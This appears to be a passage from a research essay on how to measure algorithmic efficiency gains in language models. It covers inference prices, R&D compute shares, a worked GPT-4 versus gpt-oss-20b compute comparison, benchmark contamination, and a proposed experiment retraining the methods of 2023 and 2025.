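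People disagree about whether longer answers should count against a model. Some argue that they should, because training compute was a good proxy for total cost only until reasoning models arrived. Others argue that reasoning training is a better method, just as the transformer was, and that a single answer often costs too little to matter. The cost does seem negligible for someone who needs a few hundred answers, but not for a company serving millions of people.

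### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of answers directly. They took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. A model with cheap tokens therefore gets no credit if it writes ten times as many. They then fitted

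log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time,

where β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price for a fixed score. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, the price fell by 5 to 10 times a year on GPQA Diamond and the mock mathematics contest. When they included every model, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

Competition and cheaper hardware account for some of this. Anyone can offer a model whose weights are public, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked at these models separately and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

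This is consistent with the 3× a year estimated for training compute but doesn't necessarily confirm it, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, as DeepSeek did. The price then falls because training compute rises, and neither of the two corrections removes this effect. Distillation has a similar result. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in these ways takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. At that rate, developers could lower the cost of answers by 3× a year without any new methods if they increased training compute by 3 to 9 times a year. They probably used some new methods and some additional training compute.

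The rate also varied with the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which probably includes GPT-4's score of 31%. The data start a year after GPT-4's release, so they miss any price cuts before then. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had prices for only 19 models, too few to show that there was any progress.

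Meanwhile, the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, because people tested larger models that reasoned for longer. So the price of matching GPT-4's scores can fall while people who always use the best model pay more.

### Post-training, experiments and failed runs

For most reasoning models, only the developer knows how much compute went into post-training. Ho and Berg thought it most likely added less than 20% to the compute of the early reasoning models they studied. The share has probably risen since. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The main estimate of post-training progress that Epoch AI could find is Anthropic's 3× a year, which Anthropic calls informal and doesn't explain.

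Chip-hours are a poor substitute for a FLOP count here because reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more often than ordinary training does, as the model spends much of the time writing its own attempts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for ordinary training, with even lower figures for reinforcement learning in its detailed calculation. The earlier FLOP estimate for gpt-oss-20b was based on 30 to 50% throughout. If OpenAI used many of the 210,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, that estimate is too high.

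The cost of experiments is a much larger omission. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final training runs of released models, including post-training, with the companies' total spending on research and development compute. The figures for two Chinese companies come from documents the companies published before listing on the stock exchange.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
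|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Nobody has published how much of it went to failed runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose compute Denain and Wu could estimate only roughly. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

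If these shares apply to DeepSeek, its $5.6 million training run implies total research spending of about $25 million to $58 million. This range is still a guess, but it is a better estimate of the cost of developing such a model from scratch than the cost of the training run alone.

Leaving out experiments matters less for the ratio between two models. If OpenAI and DeepSeek spent the same share of their compute on final runs, the saving is 6.4-fold with or without experiments. But a company that copies known methods may need fewer experiments. If final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's compute when it developed GPT-4 and 22.6% of DeepSeek's, counting all research compute would raise the saving to about 15-fold. There is little evidence that followers save this much. MiniMax's share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Epoch AI points out that both companies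 still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The shares are also measured in dollars, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending because research jobs keep chips less busy than large training runs do.

### GPT-4 against gpt-oss-20b under three rules

A worked comparison shows how much the counting rule matters. It uses the following figures.

| | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-20b |
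|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 2.1e25 FLOP (estimate) | 3e23 FLOP (estimate) |
| Extra for post-training | none (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| Active parameters | 270 billion (inferred from leaks) | 3.6 billion (assumed) |
| Tokens per answer | 500 (assumed) | 10,000 (assumed) |
| Inference compute per answer | 2.7e14 FLOP | 7.2e13 FLOP |

The 3e23 FLOP figure, the middle of the earlier estimate from chip-hours, may already include post-training. If so, the extra 20% counts some compute twice. gpt-oss-20b is given 20 times as many tokens as GPT-4, which is at the low end of the 20- to 60-fold increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

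| What counts | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-20b | Saving | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 2.1e25 | 3e23 | 70× | 5.8× |
| Final run and post-training | 2.1e25 | 3.6e23 | 58× | 5.4× |
| Both, plus 1 billion answers | 2.13e25 | 4.3e23 | 49× | 5.0× |
| Both, plus 10 billion answers | 2.4e25 | 1.1e24 | 22× | 3.6× |
| Both, plus 100 billion answers | 4.8e25 | 7.6e24 | 6.3× | 2.1× |

One hundred million people asking three questions a day would get about a hundred billion answers in a year. At that level of use, the saving is less than a tenth of the figure for the final run alone. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and answers without long reasoning, so at 500 tokens per answer its saving only rises from 6.4-fold to 6.9-fold. The tenfold difference between the two models therefore disappears, and both imply a gain of 2× to 3× a year.

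Post-training makes little difference in this example. Even if it took as much compute as the rest of training, the saving excluding inference would still be 35-fold. Answer length matters far more. If gpt-oss-20b used 60 times as many tokens per answer as GPT-4, it would save only about 2.2-fold over 100 billion answers, and at 75 times as many it would use as much compute per answer as GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 is a larger reasoning model, with ten times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-20b. At 10,000 tokens per answer, R1 would use 2.7 times as much compute per answer as GPT-4.

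The comparison omits the compute needed to read the question and to attend to earlier tokens, which would add more to long answers than to short ones. It also treats all answers as equally good. This understates gpt-oss-20b's advantage on hard mathematics, where GPT-4 would often fail however many times it tried, and overstates it on obscure facts. Answering an easy question doesn't take 10,000 tokens, so the saving in everyday use would probably be larger than the bottom row suggests.

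### Tests that favour later models

All of these savings depend on the models' scores being comparable, but later models have two advantages. Their training text is more likely to contain the test questions, which researchers call contamination. Their developers also know which kinds of tests people will use and can train the models on similar tasks. Even a modest boost in scores from either can look like a large efficiency gain.

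In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested GPT-3 models and several open ones on datasets released before and after the models' training text was collected. After allowing for difficulty, the models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training text, they rarely did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. Those models are much weaker than GPT-4, so the results show that contamination is a real problem but not how large it is for 2025 models.

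Practice on similar tasks is legitimate, but it may explain more of the apparent progress. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared older and newer models' MMLU scores with their pre-training compute. The newer models seemed to use compute better, but when every model received relevant training before the test to adjust for practice, old and new models followed the same scaling law.

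Taken literally, this means that the newer models had no advantage on MMLU except practice. That would be a serious problem for using MMLU to measure improvements in architecture. It is less of a problem for the GPT-4 question, because practice can still let a developer reach GPT-4's score with little compute. But the model's advantage may not extend to tasks it hasn't practised.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found much the same for mathematical reasoning. They compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various groups had trained further. The trained versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then put every model through two short stages of reinforcement learning:

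1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It attempts the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the answers, and receives a reward when it agrees with its own most common answer.

After this training, the gap almost vanished. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, with nearly identical results. One exception was the version distilled from R1, which kept a consistent lead, so distillation from a strong model seems to add something that this training doesn't.

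The procedure is a form of reinforcement learning, so it may give the base model some of the same skill that the other groups' training did. The result shows that the skill takes little extra training to bring out, but it doesn't show that the earlier gains were fake.

Checks with fresh or withheld tests have been more reassuring. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented post-training recipe, compares results on the tests that guided its development with results on unseen tests of the same skills. On average, the training data that worked best on the familiar tests also worked best on the unseen ones. But some habits carried over badly. For example, the models tended to write answers in the typesetting language LaTeX even on a mathematics test that didn't call for it.

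*OpenGameEval* (2026) tests models on programming tasks inside a game engine. Its 46 core tasks without public solutions have been available since October 2025, and the 38 with public solutions came out in April 2026. If exposure to the older prompts and checks had helped newer models, their scores should have risen more on the October tasks. The difference in improvement was +0.7 points for Claude models, +2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini, so there was no consistent effect. The margin of error was wide, though, and this comparison can't detect practice that helps with both groups of tasks.

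Tests of agents raise a further difficulty. Developers now train models to use tools and work through many steps, and OpenAI did much less of this for GPT-4, so a low score may partly reflect an unfamiliar format. Wang and Heckel saw this on a version of a medical benchmark in which the model must request examinations and test results before making a diagnosis. Base models scored poorly at first, but after the two stages of practice their accuracy was comparable to doctors'. When an index adds more agent tasks, older models fall behind for reasons that have little to do with training efficiency. This is a reason to give less weight to fast catch-up rates based on broad indexes, such as MIRI's.

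It is unclear how large the discount should be. Anson Ho thinks tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. He admits he can't be more precise. The results on MMLU and mathematics suggest a larger discount, at least for those tests.

### Cheaper old tasks and newly possible ones

Even a perfect measurement of the saving in matching GPT-4's abilities would not show how fast the best models are improving. Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, separates efficiency from capability in a model of AI research. He defines efficiency as how much useful work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability as the share of all tasks that AI can perform. He counts better work on the same task as efficiency because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within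 a task.

He doesn't assume this across tasks. Many first-year students working together can't necessarily replace one exceptional researcher, and many copies of a weak model can't necessarily replace a strong one. In his model, research needs many kinds of task, and the tasks that AI can't do limit the total. However cheap and plentiful AI labour becomes, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

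where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value from earlier models of AI and economic growth. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited cheap compute raises research capacity at most 5.9-fold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Cutting the cost of the tasks it can already do doesn't change either limit. Conversely, making AI able to do more tasks without making it more efficient spreads the same compute more thinly.

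Matching GPT-4 with less compute makes training more efficient but doesn't necessarily extend what models can do. A 70-fold saving lets someone train 70 models like GPT-4 with the compute once needed for one, but all 70 may still fail at a task that GPT-4 can't do. Effective compute hides this distinction because it assigns a number even to improvements that the old method might never have reached.

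Even the best published evidence on efficiency is limited. Tadepalli combined four estimates: 3.2× a year from inference prices, 2.7× from language-model training, 2.5× from image recognition and 1.09× from language-model changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. He gave inference prices half of the total weight, because his model concerns the cost of running AI researchers, and got 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Inference prices are the least relevant of the four to the cost of training a model like GPT-4. The geometric mean of the other three is about 1.9× a year, which is probably too low for catch-up because none of them includes reasoning training.

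Tadepalli wanted to know whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without more compute or staff. He calculated that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than learning all his other inputs combined.

### Retraining the methods of 2023 and 2025

The most direct way to measure the rate would be to train models with the methods of 2023 and 2025 on the same data, at several scales. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a small experiment of this kind, which added known improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured how much compute each one saved in reaching the same loss. Because the experiment used only one model size, it can't show whether the savings grow with compute.

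A better version would use budgets of 1e20, 1e21, 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP, tune both methods' settings equally carefully, and complete the learning-rate schedule in every run. Training three model sizes at each of the lower budgets and one at the highest would take about 2.7e23 FLOP for both methods together, excluding tuning. That is slightly less than gpt-oss-20b took, and would cost about $370,000 at the same efficiency and $2 per chip-hour.

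If a few architecture changes explain most past progress, the two methods should perform almost equally well on the same data, since both use transformers and balance parameters and tokens sensibly. Byrnes's rate of 30% a year implies a gain of only 1.7× over two years. If many small improvements to the methods themselves compound at 3× a year, the gain over the same period should be about 9×. If the gap widens as the budget grows, that would support the view that some newer methods matter mostly at scale.

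Repeating the runs with the best data of 2025 would double the cost and show how much data contributes. A large improvement for both methods would favour Millidge's explanation. This second set of runs should include versions with and without text written by stronger models, to show how much that text helps. Every model should then get the same post-training and the same practice on the test tasks, and be tested on questions written after all the data were collected. Recording the number of tokens in each answer would show how much of any remaining gain came from longer reasoning.

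The largest runs would still use only 1/210 of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Companies such as OpenAI have probably made comparisons closer to GPT-4's size but haven't published them.
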